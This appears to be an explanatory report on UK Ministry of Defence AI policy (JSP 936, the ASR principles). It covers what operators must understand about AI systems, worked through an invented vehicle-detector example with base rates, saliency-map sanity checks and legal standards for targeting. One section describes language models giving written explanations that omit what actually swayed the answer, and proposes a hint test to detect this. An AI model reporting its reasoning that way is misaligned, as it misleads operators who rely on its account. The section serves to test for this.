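# What operators of AI systems in UK defence must understand, and how to test it

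## What UK defence policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) across its work, from the back office to the battlefield. Its policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022), or the ASR policy, sets out five ethical principles, one of which covers how well its people must understand the AI they work with. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turned these principles into detailed directions. It is a Joint Service Publication, a standing instruction for the armed forces and the ministry's civil servants, and is known in defence as JSP 936.

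Both documents cover designers, commanders, maintainers, regulators and allies as well as operators, the people who use an AI-enabled system for its task. Operators are usually the first to encounter the system's mistakes. A team developing such a system for operators has to work out what they need to understand, and then test whether they understand it.

### A vehicle detector and its analyst

The policy is written in very general terms, so here is an invented example. An image analyst in an intelligence unit receives aerial images of a large area and looks for one type of military vehicle. Software cuts each image into small squares, called tiles, and marks the tiles in which it detects that vehicle. The analyst decides which marks to report to a commander. In testing, the software found 95% of the vehicles and wrongly marked 2% of the tiles that had none. How often a mark is right depends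 on both of those rates and on how common the vehicles are in the images.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) treats software like this as an ordinary use of AI. Its first example of what JSP 936 covers is object detection for intelligence and surveillance. Recognising subjects of interest in sensor data is also the first of six "problem spaces" in the MOD's AI playbook, according to techUK's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre publishes Defence AI Playbook*.

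The detector uses machine learning. Developers collected many images in which people had marked the vehicles, and a training program adjusted the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's marks mostly matched the human ones. Because the model learned from these examples rather than from a written rule, its developers may be unable to state the rule it uses, and it may not be one a person would use. If nearly all the vehicles in the training images stood on tracks, the model may have learned partly to look for tracks.

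For each possible vehicle, the model produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software shows a mark when the score passes a threshold that the developers chose. An analyst can safely read a score of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that the mark is right only if somebody has checked, on images like the ones now on the screen, that marks with that score are right about nine times in ten.

A system's operating conditions, which JSP 936 calls its "operational design domain", are those its developers designed and tested it for. Suppose that for the detector these are daylight, clear weather, open farmland and one model of camera. The 95% and 2% figures hold in those conditions but may be badly wrong over a snow-covered town, even though the screen will look much the same. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in paragraph 74 of JSP 936 that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its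 operating conditions or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside them.

### The principle of Understanding

Under the third of the five principles, "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must also make the means of reaching that understanding an explicit part of the system.

Nearly every word of this is elastic. Which individuals are relevant? How much is appropriate? In the annex to the ASR policy the Ministry of Defence ties the level to what a person needs to know in order to act ethically in a given role and with a given system, so the analyst and the engineer who maintains the detector may need quite different things. It then lists what the understanding might consist of:

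- the general characteristics, benefits and limitations of AI systems
- the purposes of the particular system and the correct environment for its use, including situations in which nobody should use it
- the system's performance and its potential fail states, meaning the ways in which it can break down

For the analyst, the first item might mean knowing that a trained model can give a high score to what is plainly a barn. The second would include knowing that the detector looks for only one type of vehicle, so an unmarked tile may still contain another type. Fail states are the least obvious. If ice on the camera lens blurs the images, the software may stop marking anything, and on the screen this is hard to distinguish from a day when there is nothing to mark.

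Understanding "may include" the first item on the list, "may require" the second and "may also demand" the third, so a team chooses among them according to the role. The next sentence of the annex, however, requires defence personnel to have suitable training and to be competent to operate or understand these tools. The ministry also concedes that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully. For these, it accepts instead the ability to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable.

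The principles are ministerial policy, not statute. The Ministry of Defence states that they do not change existing legal obligations, including those under the law of armed conflict.

### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

Part 1 of JSP 936 is a directive that all Ministry of Defence (MOD) staff have to apply in every phase of an AI system's life, from the first idea to disposal. In it, "must" marks a compulsory action, and "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff have to consider and apply as far as the context allows. The directive affects suppliers mainly through their contracts, and the MOD recommends but does not require that those contracts address the need for people to understand the AI.

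The "must" requirements also allow some flexibility. In a cover note, the ministry describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also tailor requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Older AI already in service "should", rather than "must", align with the publication.

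These are the paragraphs of Part 1 that bear most directly on operators.

| Paragraph | What the team, or the ministry, has to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 39–40 | Identify a digital system as AI-based, and state on its products that AI helped to make them | Must |
| 61 | Identify the groups who deal with the system, and analyse their interactions to determine what understanding each needs | Must |
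| 62 | Fit explanations to the needs of each group | Should |
| 63 | Provide mechanisms for an appropriate level of understanding, including awareness that the system contains AI | Should |
| 64 | Take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when giving people insight into the system | Must |
| 64 | Find another route to sufficient understanding where these rule out full visibility | Should |
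| 65 | Understand how the AI behaves in combination with the other systems it interacts with | Should |
| 75 | Define the operating context and communicate it to operators | Must |
| 122 | Identify users and their needs, write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in development and testing | Must |
| 123c | Apply principles of transparency and explainability to the design, and build interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour | Should |
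| 130 | Consider, when analysing training needs, the users' need to understand behaviour, performance and limitations and to calibrate their trust | Should |
| 167 | Design models to give appropriate explanations and understandable measures of uncertainty | Should |
| 184 | Analyse all AI-related roles for the competence they require | Should |
| 185 | Give all staff training and supervision until they are sufficiently competent | Must |

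The central requirement is in paragraph 61, which calls for a level of understanding of AI systems "sufficient for their responsible development and use" and obliges teams to work out what that level is. A team must derive it from what the analyst actually does with the detector (scan the marks, open some of the tiles, pass a few on), rather than just declare that the analyst needs to know the basics. As background, the Ministry of Defence says in paragraph 59 that understanding comes from a combination of transparency, which is roughly openness about how a system works, and explainability, the ability to account for its results in terms a person can follow. In paragraph 60, it admits that a single decision may not be explainable, so understanding has to depend heavily on testing.

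The original text of the principle, which JSP 936 repeats word for word, uses "must" for mechanisms for understanding, but the elaboration in paragraph 63 uses "should" for the same mechanisms. A cautious team will follow the stronger wording, since the ministry reprinted it in the directive and did not withdraw it, but a supplier who wanted to do less could cite the weaker wording. Displaying explanations and measures of uncertainty on the screen is also only recommended (paragraphs 123c and 167), so a team could give the analyst a detector with no confidence scores and still comply, if it had considered them and had a reason to omit them.

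Paragraph 75 requires the team to tell the analyst about the operating context, which here means the daylight, the farmland and the camera, even if the interface explains nothing else. The labels in paragraphs 39 and 40 have the simpler purpose of showing that a model made the marks. An analyst who does not know this has no reason to wonder what the model learned from. The commander who reads the report needs the same warning.

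Paragraph 122 comes from human-centred design, the practice of designing a system around the people who will use it and trying it out with them. It makes three activities compulsory. The second, which is the most important here, is to turn user needs into written requirements, each with an acceptance criterion, a result set before the test that the system must achieve to meet the requirement. The third also covers software updates and tests after developers retrain a model, so the analyst stays involved after the detector enters service.

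In paragraph 129, the Ministry of Defence calls training for users "critical" and says it is "essential" that it cover a wide variety of scenarios. These include edge cases (unusual situations near the limits of what the system can handle) that put the person and the machine under strain and force them back to older ways of working. For the analyst, that would mean sessions in which the detector fails and the search continues by eye. The aim is calibrated trust, in which the analyst relies on the detector's marks about as much as their accuracy justifies, more over farmland in June and much less in falling snow. The paragraph's training requirements use neither "must" nor "should", the two words the document defines, so it is hard to know how binding "essential" is. Paragraph 130, on the analysis of training needs, uses "should".

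In paragraph 42, outside the principle itself, the Ministry of Defence recommends that, where AI gives an operator "advice", the team identify what other sources of information there are and where they come from, to understand how much the AI may influence the decision. If the analyst also has radar and reports from people on the ground, they can check a wrong mark against them. If the detector is the only thing that examines most of the tiles, almost all of its errors there will reach the report uncorrected, so the analyst needs to understand the detector better.

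### No test and no pass mark

Part 1 contains no method for establishing that an operator has the required understanding, and no score at which that understanding counts as sufficient. It also does not require operators to demonstrate their understanding in the way that teams must demonstrate the AI's performance. Under paragraph 76, a team must define performance targets for the AI and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Under paragraph 170, it must demonstrate the AI across its whole range of operating conditions, including edge cases.

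For military equipment, teams must follow the MOD's established human factors process, set out in a separate publication, JSP 912. However, the MOD notes that neither JSP 912 nor the accompanying defence standard specifically addresses AI. According to paragraph 182, the MOD had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role when the directive was published. The MOD adds that most of the roles already existed for other systems, and that their competencies may need to be reviewed when AI is introduced. Leaders at every level are then responsible for ensuring that staff stay competent (paragraph 183).

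There is a reasonable argument for leaving this open. JSP 936 covers language models that answer personnel queries as well as software that plans missions, and one examination with one pass mark would not suit that range. The ministry makes the general point in paragraph 50, where it expects a good result to look different in each use case. A fixed test would also soon be out of date.

"Sufficient" then means whatever a project can persuade somebody to accept. One team might hold a two-hour briefing and file the attendance list, while another might show twenty analysts wrong marks and count how many they caught, and both could report that their operators have an appropriate understanding. The duty to write acceptance criteria does not rule out the first team's approach, because paragraph 122 lets the project choose its requirements. A criterion that analysts can read the labels on the screen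 would satisfy the paragraph's wording without testing whether they know when to disbelieve a mark.

The compulsory paragraphs are still hard to obey without some kind of test. Paragraph 185 requires training and supervision to continue until a person is sufficiently competent, so the team needs a way to tell when that has happened. Paragraph 61 requires the team to determine a level of understanding, which is of little use if no one checks it. There is also a duty to write acceptance criteria, and paragraph 148 recommends that every requirement come with information on how the team will demonstrate it. Together, these provisions are most naturally read as requiring the project to devise the test itself. The ministry does not say this explicitly, so a team should get the agreement of whoever will judge its evidence before it builds a trial on this interpretation.

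### Part 2, the handbook and the policy refresh

A test of operators' understanding would most likely be in Part 2 of JSP 936, which the MOD intended as guidance and best practice for complying with Part 1. The MOD planned to develop Part 2 during 2024 and, in the meantime, circulated preliminary material internally: guidance on the role of the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who is accountable for applying the AI principles in each major MOD organisation; a template for model cards, which are short records of what a model is for and how well it performs; an ethical risk framework; assurance questions; and case studies. Part 2 is not public, so a supplier has to ask its MOD customer whether it contains a method for checking operators' understanding.

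Early in 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which supports AI adoption across the ministry, issued a more practical guide, the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. *AI and Defence*, an article by Tom Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon, says the handbook covers a system's life cycle and includes templates for model cards and for "system cards", which record risks at the level of the whole system. The handbook sorts the people involved into business, technical and user groups, and stresses the need for all three so that testing covers operational as well as technical matters. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. He mentions no procedure for finding out whether users understand a system, but a lawyer's summary could easily leave one out, so this is weak evidence that the handbook lacks one. A team with access to the handbook should check it before inventing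 a procedure.

*Laying the Groundwork* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), the ministry's October report on the RAISOs' first annual statements, describes the translation of policy into usable guidance for specific cases as "an ongoing task". The most significant difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. More than half of the ministry's component organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by then, but this does not show what people learned. Outside the ministry, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying Part 1 through a structured review of its requirements.

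The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that on 3 December the head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, told outside experts that the strategic approach needed a refresh. He saw this as an opportunity to reaffirm the ethical principles, so the rule on understanding looked likely to survive. Panel members wanted more emphasis on ways for a person to disagree with the machine. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that false information from an AI system that supports targeting decisions does harm only if a human accepts it as true and acts on it. Efforts to reduce the risk therefore had to concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. This is a more demanding idea of understanding than anything in the ASR annex, where an operator could meet every item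 by knowing facts.

The emphasis then shifted to speed in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter that the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the ministry's most senior officials sent to all staff on 10 June. They promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", set up a taskforce to get AI to the front line quickly, and asked for a cultural shift away from scepticism and occasional use. The actions they listed included updating the Defence Skills Framework, working on the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, and working with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on ways to evaluate any model rapidly. They did not list a check on whether operators understand what they use. The push for everyone to use AI more makes such a check more pressing, since many new users will have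 had little time with the systems.

The government has since changed. A Cabinet Office release of 2 December 2026, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, names Wes Streeting as Defence Secretary and Healey as Chancellor, and shows the taskforce continuing. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls on the new ministers to adopt safeguards, including mandatory testing. In early December there was no public sign of the new Strategic Approach, a replacement for the ASR policy, or an edition of JSP 936 later than version 1.1 (November 2024). The Ministry of Defence had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026, though it may have taken place without producing a new edition.

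Teams should still work from the existing texts. GOV.UK, the government's website, labels the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* as a publication of the 2019 to 2022 Johnson government, but this label only records the policy's origin and does not mean it has been withdrawn. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre was still directing readers to the policy in September 2026. A team starting on a vehicle detector now should write its requirements against version 1.1, record the version number in its project documents, and ask the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit about planned changes, because a new edition may well be published before the detector is finished.

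## Understanding outputs, behaviour and reasoning

The Ministry of Defence uses one word, "understood", for several kinds of knowledge. One analyst may know that only a third of the vehicle detector's marks are right, another that it does badly over snow, and another that it learned partly to look for tracks in the ground. Each could still make a mistake that the others would avoid. International discussions of military AI use "transparency" just as loosely. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on the subject, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency. A team that has to write a requirement and test it needs a more exact definition.

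- Understanding of outputs is knowing what an output means, how certain it is and what the operator may conclude from it.
- Understanding of behaviour is knowing when, how often and in what way the system is right or wrong, well enough to anticipate it.
- Understanding of reasoning is knowing how the system arrives at its outputs, either in general (how the detector turns any tile into a score) or in one case (why it marked this tile).

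People often understand one of a system's outputs, behaviour or reasoning without understanding the other two. Most drivers can read a fuel gauge, some have noticed that theirs sticks near empty, and few could explain how it measures the fuel.

### What a mark is worth

The detector's test figure of 95% is the share of vehicles that it finds. A hurried reader might well mistake this for the chance that a mark is right, which can be very different.

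Suppose the analyst receives 10,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain the vehicle. The detector marks 95 of those, along with 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. Of the 293 marked tiles, 95 (32%) contain the vehicle.

Now suppose a brigade has moved into the area and 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles hold the vehicle. The detector marks 950 of them and wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,000, which is 180. Of the 1,130 marks, 950 are right, or 84%. Each mark is now probably right rather than probably wrong, although it looks the same as before.

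| Tiles with the vehicle, out of 10,000 | Correct marks | False marks | Marks that are right | Vehicle tiles missed | Unmarked tiles that hold the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% | 1 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% | 5 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% | 50 | about 1 in 180 |

If a share *p* of the tiles hold the vehicle, the detector finds a share *s* of those and wrongly marks a share *f* of the rest. The share of marks that are right is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). This is quicker to work out using odds, because a mark multiplies the odds that a tile holds the vehicle by *s*/*f*, which is 47.5 here. If 100 of 10,000 tiles hold the vehicle, the odds are 1 to 99 before the mark and 47.5 to 99 after it. The analyst does not need the algebra but must know that a mark is more likely right than wrong only when more than about 2% of the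 tiles hold the vehicle.

When the brigade arrives, operators can trust the marks more. They can trust unmarked tiles less, because the system now misses ten times as many vehicles.

Confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose the developers checked the scores on images in which one tile in ten contained the vehicle, and found that marks scoring 0.9 were right 90% of the time. In an area where only one tile in a hundred contains the vehicle, but the images are otherwise the same, the system will still display 0.9 for such marks, but they will be right only 45% of the time.

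An analyst who understands outputs in this way can word a report properly ("possible vehicle, unconfirmed"), decide how many marks to open before reporting any, and avoid treating a blank tile as proof that a field is empty. They still do not know whether a particular mark is correct, and they cannot tell whether the 95% and 2% figures hold today.

### When and how the detector fails

Suppose the detector usually produces about 293 marks, but one day in August it produces 1,130. If the two rates still hold, about 1,000 tiles now contain the vehicle and 84% of the marks are right. But the detector may instead be marking harvesting machinery left in the fields. With the usual 100 vehicle tiles and a false-mark rate of about 10.5%, it would also produce 1,130 marks, but only 8% of them would be right.

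The calculation cannot separate these two cases. An analyst who understands the detector's behaviour, including that it confuses harvesters with the vehicle, would at least suspect the second case and would check a sample of the marks before telling the commander that a brigade had arrived.

It also breaks down averages that hide a weakness. Suppose 80 of the 100 vehicles stood in the open and 20 at the edge of a wood, and the detector found 79 of the first group and 16 of the second. It found 95% overall but missed one in five of the vehicles beside the trees. An analyst who knows this will search the tree lines by eye and leave the open fields to the software.

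Knowledge of a system's behaviour comes from testing and experience, so it is most limited where nobody has tested the system. It also applies to groups of cases, so the analyst may know that marks near farm buildings are usually wrong without knowing whether the mark beside a particular barn is wrong.

Knowing broadly how the detector reasons helps operators anticipate errors in situations that nobody has tested. If the detector did learn to look for tracks, it may well miss a vehicle parked on concrete, and may mark bare tracks left by a vehicle an hour ago. It also helps to know what information the detector does not use. It scores each tile on its own, so the score does not take into account yesterday's image of the same field, or the fact that the only bridge into the area could not carry such a heavy vehicle. This knowledge gives operators reasons to suspect an error, but somebody still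 has to count how often the detector makes it.

The analyst would probably most like to know why the detector marked this tile, but even an accurate explanation would not establish whether there is a vehicle in the field. If the mark depended almost entirely on the tracks, the analyst would be right to distrust it, though a vehicle might still be standing at the end of them. The detector might also have responded to the right features, the hull and the gun barrel, on an inflatable decoy.

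### What a heat map computes

Such an account is hard to get. The usual attempt for images is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture that is meant to highlight the parts that mattered to the model's answer.

In the simplest version, the software calculates how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score. If *x* stands for all the pixel values and *S*(*x*) for the score, the map is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that has two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is the two weights, so if *w*₁ is 5 and *w*₂ is 1, a small change in the first input changes the output five times as much as the same change in the second.

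In a real detector, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes to each one. It therefore does not show whether the mark would disappear if the tracks were not there, which is what the analyst wants to know. Other methods modify this calculation. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Another, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

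Adebayo and colleagues tested whether some heat maps depend on the model at all. Heat maps look convincing because the bright area usually sits on the object, whether or not the map reflects what the model learned. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output end of the network and continuing until nothing learned was left. They redrew the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

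Scrambling the network changed the plain gradient map and the map from GradCAM, a method that uses a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, and a method that combines it with GradCAM, produced the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

In maps made with integrated gradients, or with the gradient multiplied by the pixels, the signs of the values became disordered almost as soon as the researchers began randomising the network. These signs separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. A statistical comparison of signed values detected the damage, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed it.

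In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the model until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. For a handwritten zero, several methods still produced maps that traced the digit, as if the model had recognised it. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

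Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to an edge detector, a simple filter that draws a line wherever the brightness changes sharply. It needs no training and no model, yet its pictures look very similar to some of the heat maps. A map that neatly outlines the vehicle for the analyst may therefore be outlining whatever is in the tile, and might outline the barn in the same way.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes this result, arguing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. Some of its experiments used composite images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, so the researchers knew where a good map should point. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. It highlighted the right object and produced a different map for a random model. A method's failure on ordinary photographs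 may therefore be partly due to the photographs. The paper concedes, however, that nobody knows what the correct map is for ordinary photographs.

Some newer designs do better, such as the image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose maps change greatly when its weights are randomised. The procedure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that locate objects in a scene, which are closer to the vehicle detector. A team that wants to put heat maps on the analyst's screen should run these tests first and drop any method that fails, unless there is a good explanation for the failure.

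Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the model. If the map highlights both the turret and the tracks, it still does not show which of them the score depended on. Painting out the tracks and running the detector again is cruder but may be more informative. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the tracks probably mattered, although the editing itself may have caused the drop if the edited image is too unlike the training images. A developer with a free afternoon can do this more easily than an analyst in the middle of a shift.

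### Written reasoning from a language model

Some systems give reasons in words. Suppose the unit adds a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. The model uses the detector's marks and other reports to draft a line for the commander. It might write that the object is probably the vehicle because it has a tracked hull and stands near a known depot. This seems to provide the explanation that the heat map did not.

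The model writes its explanation the same way it writes its conclusion, by repeatedly calculating a likely next piece of text from everything before it. No step in this process copies the actual causes of the conclusion into the explanation. Training favours text that people or automatic graders judge to be good, so a tidy explanation can score well even if it is incomplete. If the model states its conclusion first, the reasons it writes afterwards cannot have produced that conclusion.

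Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer depends on these steps, but also on everything else in the model's input. The order of the reports, the wording of the request, or a remark from the previous shift that the depot is "definitely active" could sway the conclusion without appearing in the steps.

A team can test whether a model's written explanations reflect how it reached its answers. The team gives the model the same cases twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that an earlier analyst identified the object as a rocket launcher. Among the cases where the answer switched to match the hint, the team counts how many explanations mention it. Each case needs several repeats because a model's answers may vary from one run to the next even without a hint. If the explanations rarely mention a hint that clearly changed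 the answer, operators should not treat them as a record of how the model reached its conclusions.

In paragraph 37 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence warns that believable but wrong outputs from generative AI, including language models, may mislead operators into poor decisions. Believable but wrong explanations could do the same. An analyst can still make use of such an explanation by checking its claims, for example whether the image shows a tracked hull, or whether there is a depot nearby and who reported it. The answers are useful whether or not those facts influenced the model's output.

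### Is performance enough?

Because reasons for individual outputs are so hard to obtain, the Ministry of Defence relies on testing instead in paragraph 60 of JSP 936. It argues that performance is what matters, and that people who know the overall level of risk can judge whether a system is safe and worth using.

Doctors have given general anaesthetics since the 1840s with only a partial account of how they work, because experience showed that they worked and how often they caused harm. Others can also check a system's performance by repeating the test, whereas a wrong explanation may be convincing. Insisting on an explanation can mean accepting worse performance. If the only fully explainable detector found 80% of the vehicles instead of 95%, choosing it would mean missing another 15 in every 100.

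This is a strong argument for most purposes, and the difference between 32% and 84% is surely more useful to the analyst than a heat map. But the comparison with medicine fails in one respect, because an anaesthetic acts on much the same human body every time, while an enemy who learns what the detector responds to can hide or fake it. The measured rates then stop applying, perhaps without anyone noticing.

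The argument also suits the decision to put the detector into service better than it suits the analyst's decisions. Putting it into service sets a policy for thousands of tiles, and a rate is the right kind of evidence for that, but the analyst has to report on one tile. If 84% of marks are right, it makes sense to open them all, but an analyst who reported every one as a confirmed vehicle would be wrong 16% of the time.

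Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo told a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that better knowledge of these systems will not remove their problems of predictability, because those problems are intrinsic to the technology. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair had asked whether the witnesses' caution came from a lack of knowledge that might later be filled. If she is right, neither testing nor explanation can make such a system fully predictable, and operators need to know where its limits lie.

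Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. The first rests only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, and it suits all sorts of artefacts. They argue that it cannot be enough for autonomous weapons, because a truly autonomous weapon will not be strongly predictable in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need the deeper trust that they place in one another, which rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks think that the ways armed forces buy such weapons, train people on them and deploy them give soldiers no way to develop that trust.

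Their argument does not fit the vehicle detector very well. *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk, describes the machines they mean, which select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, respond to shifts in context, and construct plans that go beyond a local goal. The detector only scores tiles, so the ordinary sort of trust should be enough as long as the images stay within its operating conditions. An analyst would be wasting time trying to work out the detector's values.

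It fits better if the unit later gets software that decides where the drone flies next. That software has to choose between rechecking a doubtful field and checking a new one, and no table of past results will cover every choice it makes. Here the operator does need to understand something like its dispositions, meaning what the developers trained it to pursue and what it gives up when two aims conflict. In this report's terms, that combines general understanding of reasoning with understanding of behaviour, so a team can ask for it without settling whether a machine has beliefs.

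*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for defence project teams made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, summarises Roff and Danks's proposed changes as transparent design, continuing evaluation and training in how the system makes decisions. It links all three to JSP 936.

Another response to unpredictability is to use the system more narrowly. According to *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, unreliability affects how, when and where people may use such weapons, but it does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, similarly ask for testing throughout a weapon's life, gradual introduction and clearly defined operating limits. They also ask for "appropriate explainability", so they evidently do not consider performance data sufficient.

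### Judging a target lawful

Operators most need to know the reasons for an output when the next step is an attack. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to take all feasible precautions. It also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, explains that the law judges these decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. In the Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected. A commander who makes an honest mistake on good information may have acted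 lawfully, while one who ignores the information may not have done so even if the attack happens to hit the right target.

It is unclear whether a commander who attacks because the software marked a tile has made reasonable use of the information. Trabucco and Larsen say that when nobody can trace an output back through the analysis behind it, people cannot understand how the system reached its recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. With drones and sensors, a human still did the assessment, and they worry that target-recommendation systems take over that step.

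Some conclude that the operator must have the reasons for each recommendation. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, proposed in 2013 that human control over an attack should include information on why any specific object has been suggested as a target. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the group argues that opaque systems are harder for users to understand, which makes it harder to predict outcomes and hold anyone accountable for them.

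The House of Lords committee asked for less in its December 2023 report. It wanted people who use autonomous weapons to have "sufficient technical knowledge of how the system operates and its limitations", so that they would have the confidence and capacity to override it. This combines a general understanding of reasoning with an understanding of behaviour. The UK Government agreed in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), but added that operators are unlikely to need the technical knowledge of a systems or software engineer, and that what is sufficient depends on the system. Neither the recommendation nor the reply requires a reason for each output.

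The committee was concerned with weapons, and the vehicle detector is not one. But Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* reports that legal experts at the committee's first public session were dissatisfied with any approach that left out AI used elsewhere in the targeting cycle. An image analyst's marks could well be an early part of that cycle.

Trabucco and Larsen's remedy is also more modest than their diagnosis might suggest. They want Danish commanders to have enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard. They add that a commander has a duty to disregard outputs that consistently prove wrong or unreliable. A commander can do all this with a good understanding of the system's behaviour. But it would be hard to call a commander's use of information reasonable if they had the 32% figure on file and treated a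 mark as a near certainty.

### Evidence about the target

Much of this dispute arises because people use "reasons" to mean two different things. A sound heat map shows what the detector responded to, which is a fact about the detector. A radar return from the same field, or a photograph from another angle, is evidence about what is in the field. Someone who must judge whether a target is lawful needs reasons that can be checked, and these will usually have to be evidence about the target itself.

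A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, turns this into a procedure. In its scenario, a partner nation's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes a short script of questions for the legal officer. The first is whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on the verification that the unit holds "independent of the AI". Another is where the data behind the recommendation came from, but none is about how the model arrived at the recommendation.

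Marks confirmed by independent evidence are more likely to be right. In the quieter area, 95 of the 293 marks are right, or 32%. If a radar picks up 80% of the vehicles and gives a false return from 5% of the tiles without a vehicle, it would confirm 76 of the 95 correct marks and about 10 of the 198 false ones. Of the marks the radar confirms, 88% would be right.

That figure depends on the two sources making errors independently. A metal decoy that fools the detector may also fool the radar. The analyst's second look at the same tile is only partly independent, because blur or shadow can mislead both the person and the software. If someone asks a local source about "the vehicle in that field" after the detector has marked it, the source may just be repeating the detection, and an analyst who treats that report as confirmation would be counting the detector's output twice.

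A heat map can still help if tests have measured how often marks are right depending on the feature they rest on. If marks resting mainly on tracks were right 10% of the time and marks resting mainly on the hull 50% of the time, the analyst could use a sound map to see which group a mark belongs to. The explanation would then add to the analyst's understanding of the system's behaviour, and its usefulness would depend on the quality of the test results.

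Operators need time to do all of this. Trabucco and Larsen cite reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a system that suggested people as targets, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israel Defense Forces have rejected the press account, according to the article on The Cove. Whatever the true figure, nobody could obtain and weigh independent evidence about a person in 20 seconds, even with a written explanation on the screen.

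### Which decisions need which understanding

How much an operator has to know depends on what the output is used for. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. They point out that both may make the same mistake equally often, but that the significance of the output differs. The detector could serve either purpose without a change to its code, so a team should work out what its operator must know by starting from the analyst's decisions.

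| The analyst's decision | Understanding needed | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the detector on today's images | Behaviour, including the operating conditions | Yes, if the conditions resemble those tested; otherwise general reasoning helps to identify risks, and someone has to test |
| Which marks to open, and how many | Outputs | Yes, while the measured rates hold |
| Which unmarked tiles to search by eye | Outputs and behaviour | Yes, for known weaknesses |
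| Whether a sudden change in the number of marks is real | Behaviour and general reasoning | No; the analyst must also open a sample |
| How to describe a mark in a report | Outputs | Yes, if the report gives the uncertainty; "confirmed" needs independent evidence |
| Whether to put an object forward as a target | Outputs and behaviour | No; this needs independent evidence about the object |
| Whether to report a suspected fault | Behaviour | Yes; a developer can then look for the reasons behind the particular output |

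Only the last row involves the system's reasons for a single output. The developer needs them, has the tools to examine the model, and can usually wait for the answer. A team that also wants to give the analyst such reasons should name the decision those reasons would change, and show that the reasons on the screen are the ones that affected the score.

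## Writing the requirement for a particular operator

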